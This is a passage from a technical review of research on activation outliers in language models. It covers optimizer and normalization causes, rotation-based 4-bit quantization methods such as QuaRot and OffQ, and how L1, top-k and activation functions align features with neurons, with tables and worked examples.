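In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models without outliers by changing several components at once. They replaced Adam with Muon, whose updates do not depend on the basis, and gave RMSNorm a single gain for the whole vector.

They kept Adam for the token embeddings because Muon was slow there. To stop Adam's basis from passing into the residual stream, they placed a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output layer. The first matrix lets the embeddings use different coordinates from the stream, much like the built-in rotations that Elhage and colleagues used.

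Park and colleagues trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. They report excess kurtosis, which is not comparable to He and colleagues' channel-RMS values.

| Optimizer for most weights | Optimizer for embeddings | Gains | Learned matrices | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | per channel | no | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Muon | per channel | no | 361.35 | 11.7 |
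| Muon | Adam | per channel | no | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Adam | single | no | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon | Adam | per channel | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 |
| Muon | Adam | single | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings barely helped. Replacing it in the embeddings too lowered kurtosis to 361, which is still very high. So outliers can persist under an equivariant optimizer for the weight matrices when per-channel gains remain. Switching to a single gain lowered kurtosis from 1,575 to 67, the largest drop from any one change. The remaining outliers disappeared only when the learned matrices separated the embeddings from the stream.

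This suggests that any part of training that acts on the stored axes can introduce outliers. Park and colleagues believe that outliers, once formed, spread through the rest of the network.

The study has no run that combines Adam with a single gain, so it cannot show how much the gains matter under Adam. It also has no run that combines Muon everywhere with a single gain, which would show whether the learned matrices matter without Adam.

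The full combination stayed free of outliers over a trillion tokens of training and increased training time by 2%. The resulting model still had attention sinks. In the Adam-trained model, sink heads used a few channels with very large values, whereas in the outlier-free model the values were spread over many channels. Attention sinks can therefore exist without outlier channels or massive activations.

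Abouzeid's experiment is another reason to vary normalization and optimizer together. It tested RMSNorm, DyT and Derf with both AdamW and Muon, using 1-billion-parameter models and three seeds per combination. Derf replaces DyT's hyperbolic tangent with the error function, which flattens out sooner. The table gives validation losses after 1,000 steps.

| Normalization | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
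| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 |
| DyT | 4.201 | 3.541 |
| Derf | 4.192 | 4.289 |

With AdamW, DyT and Derf both have higher loss than RMSNorm, by about the same amount. With Muon, the gap triples to 0.97 for Derf but shrinks to 0.22 for DyT. At the learning rates used, weights grew about twice as fast under Muon, which pushed 83% of Derf's outputs in a late layer close to their limits, compared with 10% under AdamW. Abouzeid measured loss and not outliers, so these results are not evidence about outlier channels. But they show that the effect of changing normalization can depend strongly on the optimizer, which a study that varies only one of them can easily miss.

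### Are outliers an artifact of the optimizer?

The best argument that outliers are an artifact is that models without them perform no worse, which would be hard to explain if outliers were essential for training. Park and colleagues' final model has a slightly lower perplexity than the Adam baseline. SOAP reduced both kurtosis and perplexity in all three of He and colleagues' architectures, and the OP block matched Pre-LN at every size. *μnit Scaling* (2025), which presents a method for training in 8-bit arithmetic, reports that standard models from 1 to 13 billion parameters had outliers at the inputs to their layers and that models trained with the new method did not, though it does not identify the mechanism.

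Outliers may still be useful in the models that have them. The best evidence that they have a function is that a single gate per token reduced them under Adam, even though the optimizer and the gains stayed the same. A pure artifact of the optimizer should not shrink when the network gets another way to control the size of its vectors.

The tiny gains on outlier channels are only limited evidence that the outliers are useful. A network that uses an outlier to rescale other channels would suppress it afterwards, but suppression would also limit the damage from an accidental outlier. The harm from clipping outliers is similarly ambiguous, because later layers could come to depend on a large value whatever first produced it.

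### Size and axis may have different causes

The two views conflict less if they explain different things. The need for rescaling may explain why the residual stream contains a very large component, while Adam and the per-channel gains explain why that component lies on a coordinate axis. This is an inference from these experiments, and none of the studies tested it directly.

Rescaling does not require an axis. Let the stream contain a component of size $c$ along some unit vector $u$, and let $x'$ be everything perpendicular to it. RMSNorm with a single gain of 1 then turns $x'$ into

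$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\; x'}{\sqrt{c^2 + \|x'\|^2}} .$$

The direction $u$ doesn't appear in this expression, so a component spread evenly over all channels shrinks the rest of the vector just as much as an outlier channel would.

If $u$ is an axis, the network can suppress the large component afterwards with one small per-channel gain. If $u$ points elsewhere and the layer has a single gain, training must instead make $Wu \approx 0$ for every matrix $W$ that multiplies the vector. Per-channel gains therefore make an axis a convenient place for the large component, but Adam can favour an axis even without them.

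This account fits He and colleagues' finding that some other optimizers left most of the tokens' shared structure off the diagonal of the Gram matrix, as we would expect if the large component remains but no longer lies on an axis. The DyT results fit too. DyT privileges the axes because it acts on each coordinate separately, but it cannot use a large value for rescaling. Its peak activations were small, so privileged axes alone are evidently not enough to make a channel large.

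One result in *From Attention to Activation* counts against the account. With ordinary softmax, the paper's GPT-2-style model still had high kurtosis without either of the proposed causes of axis alignment. In the longer runs, most of that kurtosis was on the first token, so the account may hold for the model's outlier channels but not for its massive activations.

A direct test would measure size and alignment separately. The largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix $G$, divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues, gives the share of the squared activations that lies along one direction. This share is about 50% in set A and, unlike channel-RMS kurtosis, does not change under rotation. If the reconciliation is right, replacing Adam and the per-channel gains should lower kurtosis but leave much of this share intact, while adding a gate should lower the share. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model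 would be a good place to start, because its excess kurtosis of 0.04 could mean either that the large component is absent or that it is spread over every channel.

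## What does removing outliers by rotation in quantization prove?

Quantization stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, and outliers make this difficult. A common remedy is to rotate a trained model so that no coordinate stands out. The rotated model computes the same function and often still works well when quantized to 4 bits. This proves that a trained transformer doesn't need the particular residual coordinates that hold its outliers, but it doesn't explain how the outliers got there.

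### One outlier on a 4-bit grid

The 4-bit rounding rule in *QuaRot* takes the largest absolute value in a token's vector, divides it by 7 and uses the result as the step size. Each entry then moves to the nearest whole number of steps between −7 and 7. Take the vector

$$x = (70,\ 3,\ -2,\ 1).$$

The step is 10, so the vector rounds to $(70, 0, 0, 0)$. The outlier is unchanged, but the other three values round to zero because each is smaller than half a step.

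Now rotate the vector first with a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Hx = (36,\ 32,\ 37,\ 35).$$

The largest entry is now 37, so the step shrinks to about 5.3 and the vector rounds to $(37, 31.7, 37, 37)$. Rotating back gives $(71.4, 2.6, -2.6, 2.6)$. The small values are nonzero again and have the right signs, although the last is far off. The total squared error has dropped from 14 to about 5.

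The rotation can at most halve a lone outlier when there are only four coordinates, but it divides the outlier by 64 in a stream with 4,096 coordinates.

### How QuaRot rotates a model

*QuaRot* applies this idea to a whole transformer. It relies on the rotation argument for the residual stream, but it also has to deal with vectors inside the layers, where merging a rotation into the weights is not always possible. The procedure has six steps:

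1. **Fold the gains.** Each matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that follows a normalization layer becomes $W_{\text{in}}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$, and the gains become 1.
2. **Rotate the residual stream.** The method draws random signs $s$ and sets $Q = H\,\text{diag}(s)$, with $H$ as wide as the stream. It merges $Q$ and $Q^\top$ into the weights as in the rotation argument, so this rotation costs nothing when the model runs.
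3. **Rotate the hidden neurons online.** The activation function separates $h$ from $W_{\text{in}}$, so a rotation of $h$ cannot merge into $W_{\text{in}}$. The model instead computes $Hh$ every time it runs, and $W_{\text{out}}$ absorbs the inverse, becoming $Q W_{\text{out}} H^\top$.
4. **Rotate the attention values.** Attention averages value vectors over tokens and applies no nonlinearity to their coordinates. Within each head, a rotation therefore merges into the value matrix and its inverse into the output matrix. A further online rotation mixes the heads.
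5. **Rotate the queries and keys online.** Llama models encode word order by changing queries and keys after their weight matrices, which blocks merging. Rotating both afterwards leaves their inner products unchanged.
6. **Round everything.** The weights go through GPTQ, which adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for errors in those it has. Activations go to the nearest grid point, and so do the stored keys and values of earlier tokens.

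The online rotations take little compute because multiplying a vector of width $d$ by a Hadamard matrix takes about $d \log_2 d$ operations instead of $d^2$. In *QuaRot*'s measurements, the rotations added at most 7% to the running time of a 4-bit layer.

Before the last step, the model's outputs are unchanged apart from floating-point rounding errors. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text after rounding weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits. The last column shows the results with a random orthogonal matrix in place of $Q$.

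| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit, Hadamard | 4-bit, random orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 6.10 | 7.45 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.40 | 5.84 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.79 | 4.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 8.16 | – |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.86 | 6.66 | – |

With rotation and 4-bit quantization, average accuracy on six reasoning tasks fell from 77.1% to 76.0% for Llama-2-70B, but from 79.9% to 69.2% for Llama-3-70B. At 8 bits the loss was negligible, with a perplexity of 5.50 for Llama-2-7B. SmoothQuant, an older method that rescales channels instead of rotating them, did poorly on Llama-2-7B at 4 bits, with a perplexity of 83.12.

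Rotation also makes weights easier to round, so these results don't isolate the effect of activation outliers. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, adding the rotation to GPTQ lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 8.25 to 5.60. But the benefit for weights depends on the method and the precision. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that round only weights. On Llama-2-70B, the rotation method QuIP was the best of the four at 2 bits and the worst at 3.

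### Why Hadamard rotations beat random ones

A Hadamard matrix and a random orthogonal matrix both spread an outlier over all coordinates, so the gap between them in the table is surprising. Xiang and Zhang (*DFRot*, 2024) traced the gap to the rare tokens with massive activations.

In four Llama models, rotating by a random orthogonal matrix or a Hadamard matrix reduced the 4-bit rounding error of most tokens by about the same amount. Tokens with massive activations had small errors without any rotation. The random orthogonal matrix greatly increased those errors, while the Hadamard matrix lowered them only slightly.

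RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length. If one coordinate accounts for nearly all of that length, the others are small, and rounding them causes little error. For example, $(70, 0, 0, 0)$ rounds without error on a grid scaled to its largest entry, and so does $(35, 35, 35, 35)$, the result of applying a Hadamard rotation to it. But a rotation whose first column is $(0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1)$ gives $(63, 21, 21, 7)$. With a step of 9, this rounds to $(63, 18, 18, 9)$, for a squared error of 22. The Hadamard matrix has an advantage here because it spreads a single large value into entries of equal size.

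Xiang and Zhang checked their explanation by keeping the tokens with massive activations, often fewer than one in a thousand, in 16 bits and rounding the rest.

| Model | Random orthogonal | Hadamard | Random orthogonal, massive tokens in 16 bits | Hadamard, massive tokens in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.00 | 5.51 | 5.38 | 5.40 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

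The gap between the rotations disappears, which is strong evidence that these few tokens caused it.

Xiang and Zhang then fitted the rotation to the data, giving extra weight to errors on massive tokens. Their method alternates between choosing the rounding grid and finding the rotation that brings the activations closest to it. With one text sample, this lowered the 4-bit perplexity of LLaMA3-70B by a little under 1.

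### Outliers among the hidden neurons

Some of the largest activations occur inside MLP layers. In *DuQuant*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a value of about 1,400 on a single token at the input to $W_{\text{out}}$ in an early layer of LLaMA2-7B. This value is a hidden neuron's activation, so changing the basis of the residual stream doesn't affect it.

DuQuant first rescales the channels of each linear layer's inputs, which shifts part of the difficulty of quantization to the weights. It then finds the channel with the largest outlier, rotates that channel's block to spread the outlier evenly, and repeats the search. Because these rotations mix channels only within small blocks, one block can still have larger values than another. DuQuant therefore redistributes the channels among the blocks so that each gets a similar share of those with large values, then rotates a second time. In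 4 bits, the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B rose by 0.61 and its accuracy fell by 2.71%.

### Learned rotations and accuracy in 2026

SpinQuant trains the rotation matrices by gradient descent while keeping them orthogonal, so the function the network computes before rounding never changes. *OffQ* (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) collected 4-bit results that show a modest and uneven benefit. Compared with QuaRot, SpinQuant lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 7.8 to 7.4 but raised Llama-3-70B's from 5.7 to 6.2.

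Wang and colleagues' own method, OffQ, uses the finding that high-norm tokens share one dominant direction across layers and positions in the text. It takes the token with the most extreme entry from each of a set of sample texts, estimates the direction from those tokens, and rotates the stream so that the direction lines up with a single channel. A second rotation, whose first row is constant, spreads that channel's value equally over a group of channels. Each channel in the group then has the same offset, which the rounding grid can absorb.

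In the small example, the rotated vector was $(36, 32, 37, 35)$, so a grid centred on zero leaves its negative half unused. If the grid instead runs from 32 to 37 in 15 steps, each step is $1/3$ and all four numbers fall on it exactly. The exact fit is a coincidence, but the finer step comes from the narrower range. Shifting the grid without rotating the vector would leave a squared error of about 12.

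The table compares 4-bit models. Accuracy is the average over eight reasoning tasks, and ResQ combines rotation with higher precision for one channel in eight.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, perplexity | Llama-3-8B, accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 6.1 | 67.09 | 68.45 |
| GPTQ, no rotation | 166.3 | 39.79 | 34.85 |
| QuaRot | 7.8 | 62.10 | 38.36 |
| SpinQuant | 7.4 | 63.76 | – |
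| ResQ | 7.1 | 63.91 | 65.29 |
| OffQ | 6.98 | 65.49 | 66.16 |

Wang and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, and their figure for QuaRot on Llama-3-8B differs from the 8.16 in the QuaRot paper. OffQ uses a separate grid for every 128 activations, which brings its average to 4.25 bits and gives it an advantage over methods with one grid per token. Wang and colleagues did not measure OffQ's speed.

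Even so, rotation alone can fail badly. In the Qwen column, QuaRot's perplexity on Qwen2.5-7B was 4,036, compared with 6.8 at 16 bits. The attention bias terms in Qwen2.5 models create additional outliers in the stored keys and values. OffQ treats these outliers with a rotation fitted to each head.

OffQ's fitted rotation also cannot pass through the elementwise product in a Llama-style MLP, so among the hidden neurons OffQ identifies the largest individual ones instead of a shared direction.

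### What follows from equal outputs

Rotating the residual stream preserves a transformer's outputs for any weights. This would hold for an untrained transformer, for one trained with SGD that has no outliers, and for one trained with an L1 penalty on its residual stream, so the preserved outputs are not evidence for one cause of alignment over another.

The improvement in rounding does depend on the trained weights. If activations round much better after a random rotation, their large values probably lay near the stored axes. Like a drop in per-token kurtosis, this is evidence of basis alignment but not of its cause. It also applies only to large activations, because a feature of ordinary size would not affect the step size.

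Successful rotation also doesn't show that the large direction was useless. Rotation preserves the component's length and moves it to other coordinates, where the rotated weights still use it. A test of usefulness would have to remove or change the component itself. Xiang and Zhang's experiment suggests that the model depends on the tokens with massive activations, because rounding those few tokens more finely improved the whole model's perplexity.

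The inference is even weaker for hidden neurons. QuaRot applies the activation function to the original neurons and rotates the result afterwards. Its success shows that the linear map $W_{\text{out}}$ can use $h$ in any basis if its weights change to match. It doesn't show that the activation function could work in another basis, and in general it could not. The rotated model would give the same outputs as the original whether the neurons hold single features or mixtures of many.

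### How to read a rotated checkpoint

A rotated checkpoint no longer stores the residual stream in the basis that training used. Alignment scores for its residual coordinates therefore reflect the quantization method rather than the training run.

In the earlier example set A, where one channel among 1,024 is an outlier, a Hadamard rotation hides the outlier completely. It turns the outlier's constant into an offset of 1 or −1 in every channel, so all channels become equally large. The channel-RMS kurtosis is exactly 1, and the per-token kurtosis is 2.5, below the Gaussian value. Someone who did not know about the rotation would conclude that training had treated all coordinates alike.

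A fitted rotation can also make it look as if training aligned an outlier direction with an axis when it did not. OffQ's first rotation puts most of the outlier direction into one channel, even if training had spread it over many.

The safest approach is to measure the original checkpoint. If only the rotated one is available, the researcher needs the exact matrix $Q$ to undo the rotation. Even then, $Q$ does not recover the folded gains, because the rotated file contains only their product with the next weights. Rescaling methods such as SmoothQuant can also remove an outlier channel from the measurements without any rotation, because they change the relative sizes of channels while keeping the axes.

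Hidden neurons are easier to recover because, in a QuaRot model, $h$ is still in its original basis between the activation function and the online rotation, so it should be measured there. Wang and colleagues also reorder the neurons to form groups. Reordering doesn't affect how selective each neuron is, but neuron 500 in the quantized model may not be neuron 500 in the original.

Rounding can also make activations look sparse. In set A, an outlier of about 32 gives a step of 4.6, so every value smaller than 2.3 in magnitude becomes zero, including about 98% of the values in the ordinary channels. Someone counting zeros would conclude that the code is very sparse, when the original vector was dense noise plus a constant. Sparsity measurements should therefore use activations from before rounding.

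### Rounding and kurtosis penalties during training

Rounding during training can affect which basis the model learns. Rounding each coordinate to a grid is another operation that general rotations do not preserve, so it is one more possible cause of neuron alignment, or of its absence, in a model trained this way.

Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, first tracked outliers in an ordinary training run of a 1-billion-parameter language model over 50 billion tokens. They called a channel an outlier if its average absolute value exceeded six times the layer's average. Outlier channels appeared early, mainly in the inputs of layers that read the residual stream. The inputs to $W_{\text{out}}$ mostly had none, in this model and in two public 7-billion-parameter models. An average over many tokens hides a spike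 on one of them, so this is consistent with the value of 1,400 in LLaMA2-7B. The largest outlier channels also had means far from zero, so they resemble the constant offset in set A more than a feature that is usually absent.

They then used quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. The model limits its activations to a learned range before rounding them. This clipping discourages large vectors along an axis. With a limit of 10, a vector of length 100 along one of the model's 1,920 coordinates would lose 90% of its length. A vector of the same length spread evenly over all the coordinates would have entries of about 2.3 and pass through unchanged.

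The method matched ordinary training when only the activations were in 4 bits, but it made the weights harder to round, moving the difficulty from the outlier channels to the weights that take them as input. Nrusimha and colleagues therefore also penalized the kurtosis of each layer's outputs, and the resulting model was competitive with the 16-bit baseline when both weights and activations were in 4 bits.

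A kurtosis penalty is an especially serious confound for research on neuron alignment because it trains the network to lower one of the usual measures of alignment. An outlier channel and a sparse code can have the same per-token kurtosis, so the penalty would push against both. If the same activations also had an L1 penalty, the two penalties would oppose each other, and low kurtosis would not show that L1 had failed to align features.

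### Outliers in low-precision pretraining

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked outliers through training in NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scale. Between roughly steps 400 and 5,400, large values appeared briefly in one channel and then another, and later they settled in a few fixed channels. Adam, the gains and coordinate-wise rounding treat the channels alike at the start, so which channels the outliers settle in presumably depends on initialization and data.

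These fixed channels made it practical to correct rounding errors selectively. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, correcting the worst channels and using higher precision for some sensitive operations reduced the loss gap relative to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%.

The study does not show that 4-bit rounding creates outlier channels. Its models used AdamW, which alone often produces them at ordinary precision, and Elhage and colleagues had already found that floating-point addition plays little role. Dong and colleagues link the outliers to softmax, gating, and the product of two terms in modern MLP layers, but describe their evidence as largely correlational. To isolate the effect of rounding, one would have to compare 4-bit and 16-bit runs under an optimizer that doesn't depend on the basis.

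In vision models, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S²D*, relate outliers to the largest singular values of the weights. If a weight matrix has singular values $\sigma_r$ with output directions $u_r$ and input directions $v_r$, neuron $i$ receives

$$\sum_r \sigma_r\, u_{ir}\, (v_r \cdot x) .$$

In layer 9 of the image encoder SigLIP2, the three largest singular values accounted for 99% of the absolute contributions to the largest activation, compared with 19% in the older encoder CLIP. Rotating the output does not change the singular values, so a large $\sigma_r$ can explain why the output vector is long but not why it aligns with neuron $i$. That alignment depends on whether the left singular vector $u_r$ has most of its length in entry $i$.

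During fine-tuning, their remedy penalizes the singular values raised to a power greater than two, which mainly shrinks the largest ones. This penalty is the same in every basis, so unlike a kurtosis penalty, it can reduce outliers without itself favouring or opposing any set of axes.

Chavan and colleagues blame AdamW for the outliers, but the released encoders they compare differ in more than their amount of training. They also found that fine-tuning an AdamW-trained model with Muon, an equivariant optimizer, left large outliers in place. An optimizer's effects can therefore persist after training switches to another optimizer, so a checkpoint's alignment may reflect an earlier stage of training.

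## How do L1 and top-k align features with neurons, and do neurons align without them?

An L1 penalty favours giving each feature its own neuron when few features are active at once, and a top-k rule has a similar effect. But neurons also align without either. Small networks with ordinary activation functions can end up with almost one neuron per feature, and when Bird moved the axes of the activation function, the alignment moved with them. The relevant baseline for a sparsity constraint is therefore the alignment that the activation function produces alone, and published experiments only partly provide it.

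### Two features in a linear layer

Take a linear layer with two coordinates and two features. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when present. Their directions are orthogonal and have length 1, but training can choose the angle $\theta$ between them and the axes:

$$W_1 = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta), \qquad W_2 = (-\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta).$$

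The next matrix can undo any rotation, so the task loss is the same at every angle and only the penalty can favour one.

At $\theta = 0$, each feature that is present adds 1 to the L1 norm, so the expected cost is $2p$. At 45 degrees, a single feature gives a vector like $(0.71, 0.71)$, with an L1 norm of $\sqrt 2$. If both are present, their sum is $(0, \sqrt 2)$, which also has a norm of $\sqrt 2$. The cost is therefore $\sqrt 2$ whenever at least one feature is present, and the probability of that is $1 - (1-p)^2 = p(2-p)$. The axes are cheaper when

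$$2p < \sqrt 2\, p(2-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < 2 - \sqrt 2 \approx 0.59 .$$

Above that value the features occur together so often that it is cheaper to mix them.

At angles between 0 and 45 degrees, a lone feature costs $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ and the pair costs $2\cos\theta$, which gives an expected cost of

$$2p\,\big[\cos\theta + (1-p)\sin\theta\big].$$

This rises from $\theta = 0$, peaks where $\tan\theta = 1-p$, and then falls until 45 degrees, so both the aligned and the fully mixed arrangements are local minima for any $p$ between 0 and 1.

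| $p$ | Cost on the axes | Cost at 45° | Angle with the highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 42° |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 27° |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 11° |

With $p = 0.5$, gradient descent on the penalty would reach the mixed arrangement from about 41% of random starting angles, even though alignment with the axes has a lower penalty. With $p = 0.1$, the figure is 7%. So L1 aligns rare features quite reliably, but for common ones the result depends on initialization.

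The L1 penalty is lower when features align with neurons because features are sometimes absent. If the two feature strengths are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the activations form a round cloud and the penalty is the same at every rotation. With unequal variances, the penalty depends on rotation. For standard deviations of 3 and 1, it is proportional to 4 when the features lie on the neuron axes and to 4.47 when they are rotated by 45 degrees. L1 can therefore align a layer with the principal components of its data even if nothing in the data is sparse. An L2 penalty is the same at every rotation because rotation preserves length.

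### Lowering the penalty by shrinking activations

Training can also reduce an L1 penalty without aligning anything. For any $c > 0$, ReLU satisfies $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so

$$\frac{W_{\text{out}}}{c}\,\text{ReLU}(c\,W_{\text{in}}x + c\,b) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b).$$

The network computes the same function, but its activations and its penalty are both multiplied by $c$. In the two-feature layer with $p = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.069\lambda$ higher when the features are mixed than when they are aligned. If training shrinks the activations a hundredfold, the difference falls to $0.0007\lambda$. The L1 penalty is still lower for aligned features, but the difference may now be too small to matter compared with gradient noise or Adam's dependence on the basis.

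A penalty on the residual stream of a Pre-Norm transformer is even easier to lower. RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, so the whole stream can shrink without any change to the matrices that read it.

Weight decay on $W_{\text{out}}$ limits the rescaling by penalizing larger outgoing weights. Fixing the length of each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ also limits it, but unlike fixing the norm of the whole matrix, this constraint itself singles out the neuron axes, because each column belongs to one neuron.

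### What a top-k rule changes

This rescaling does not change which entries of a vector top-k keeps, because multiplying them all by $c$ leaves their ranking unchanged.

Top-k can favour the axes for much the same reason as L1. Suppose the two-feature layer keeps only its larger entry, and the loss is the squared length it discards. If the features lie on the axes, the layer discards one whole feature when both are present, for an expected loss of $p^2$. If they lie at 45 degrees, it loses nothing when both are present but loses half the squared length of any feature that occurs alone, for an expected loss of $p(1-p)$. The axes give the lower expected loss when $p < 1/2$.

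But a top-k rule limits only how many neurons are active at once, so each neuron can still respond to several features. For example, with four neurons, $k = 2$ and six features that never occur together, each feature can have its own pair of neurons, because there are six ways to choose two neurons out of four. The rule then never discards any activation, yet every neuron responds to three features.

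A large $k$ also lets one feature use many neurons. If $k = 64$ and eight features are present, each can spread over eight separate neurons without exceeding the limit. An L1 penalty would still favour using one neuron per feature, because the spread code's L1 norm is $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$ times larger.

### One neuron per feature without a penalty

The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues show how far neurons can align with features without L1 or top-k. They randomly projected 512 synthetic features into 64 numbers and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features. The network had no normalization layers, and its loss was just the squared error.

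At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features ended up with exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. Networks trained at lower learning rates reached the same loss with far fewer monosemantic neurons, so the path of training, rather than the task, determined which kind of solution a network reached.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones mostly had positive biases. A negative bias makes a neuron selective because it cuts off weak responses. With 512 directions in a 64-dimensional space, a neuron tuned to one feature also responds slightly to the others. If the directions are random, a typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{64} \approx 0.13$, and the largest of the 511 overlaps is a little under 0.4. In one of the trained networks, the monosemantic neurons stayed at zero until their own feature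 reached a strength of about 0.4, which is just enough to cut off their responses to the other features.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to control the outcome. They started the biases near −1, so low that no neuron fired and the gradient was zero. Weight decay, applied only to the biases, then moved them toward zero until neurons began to fire. The researchers switched off the decay for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with a comparable loss. Each network still had 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of inputs, and these neurons together computed an almost linear correction to the output.

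Monosemantic neurons also became rarer as features became more common, and almost none remained when about 128 features, a quarter of the total, were present at once. The two-feature calculation predicts a similar decline under L1, but these networks had no L1 penalty, so the decline is not specific to L1. The networks also became more monosemantic with more neurons, so comparing a sparse model with a narrower dense one is unfair.

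In the same study, the best L1-regularized network had about as many monosemantic neurons as an unpenalized network with negative starting biases, but the unpenalized one had a slightly lower loss. More neurons stayed polysemantic when L1 was too weak, and the network recovered the features less well when it was too strong. It is unclear whether the L1 runs started with an average bias of zero, as stated in the text, or −1, as listed in the table of settings. If the table is right, the L1 runs already had the negative starting biases they were meant to be compared with. The described setup also doesn't prevent the rescaling, since the weight decay acted only on the biases.

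All the runs used LAMB, an optimizer that takes Adam's coordinate-wise step and rescales it for each layer. ReLU and LAMB both act on the neuron axes, so these results can't separate their effects on alignment. The output format is a less likely cause, because the network still developed roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature when it had to output a second random projection of the features instead of the features themselves.

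### Moving the activation function

Bird's autoencoder experiments separate the effect of the activation function from that of the optimizer. Bird trained the autoencoders on images using momentum gradient descent, which is rotation-equivariant, with Gaussian initial weights and no normalization or regularization. The only part of the design meant to privilege a basis was therefore the tanh function, which acted along chosen directions instead of the stored axes.

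In the earlier comparison of candidate bases, the trained networks' activations clustered around those directions and not around the stored axes. The networks showed no such pattern before training. Bird also left out the activation function just before the measured layer. That function's bounded output might otherwise have pushed activations toward particular directions even in an untrained network.

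This is the strongest evidence here for a single cause of alignment, because when Bird moved the suspected cause, the alignment moved with it. It also shows that a network can align without Adam, normalization gains or a sparsity penalty.

The alignment was uneven, though. In one network with 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions, rotating the measuring cone changed the share of images inside it by around 90% in some planes and hardly at all in many others. When the chosen directions formed a simplex (an evenly spaced set with one more direction than there are dimensions), the activations consistently clustered away from them, so privileging a set of directions doesn't guarantee that activations will align with it.

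Some aligned directions also seemed to have a meaning. In a network trained on small photographs, one direction responded negatively to ships and aeroplanes and positively to frogs, horses and deer. Bird interprets this direction as a detector for natural scenes without sky or water. Bird picked these examples by hand, and other directions showed no such pattern. The networks were small and fully connected and used a form of tanh as their activation function, so the size of the effect in a transformer with GELU or a gated activation is unknown.

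### Neurons that specialize in one part of the data

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) measured how much alignment different activation functions produce. Their data came from 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. Within cluster $c$, the target was a nonlinear function of one direction $v_c$, so a network had to identify the cluster by its mean $\mu_c$ and then use $v_c$. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on mean squared error, without cluster labels.

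A neuron with input weights $w_j$ counts as specialized if those weights lie almost entirely in the plane of one cluster's mean and predictive direction:

$$S_j = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w_j \cdot \mu_c)^2 + (w_j \cdot v_c)^2}}{\|w_j\|} \geq 0.9 .$$

A neuron with specialized weights doesn't necessarily have specialized activity, so a second score measures the share of its squared activation that comes from its own cluster. A specialized neuron is called monosemantic if this share exceeds one half. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated activation functions, in which each neuron applies a nonlinearity to one linear function of the input and multiplies the result by another. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

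| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialized (% of active) | Monosemantic (% of specialized) | Both (% of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 | 10 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 36 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 | 42 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 | 41 |

When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomized the directions of the weights, specialization fell to effectively zero, so chance doesn't explain these numbers. But the percentages can mislead. ReLU has the lowest share of monosemantic neurons but the highest number, about 400 compared with 100 to 170 for the others, because it leaves many more neurons active. The threshold of one half is also much more lenient than the 0.999 Jermyn and colleagues required, and a neuron can pass with nearly half of its activity coming from other clusters.

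In this first experiment, the means and predictive directions lay on the input axes, where a coordinate-wise optimizer might find them more easily. But specialization persisted in a second experiment, where they pointed in general directions and overlapped. Specialization also seems to help with the task. As the number of clusters grew, the networks kept their advantage over a method that learns one low-dimensional representation for all the data.

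For research on sparsity penalties, the differences between activation functions matter most. The unpenalized baseline ranges from 10% to 42% depending on the activation function, which many papers treat as a detail. A study that adds a penalty and also replaces GELU with ReLU could easily mistake the effect of one change for that of the other.

### L1 as the only source of a preferred basis

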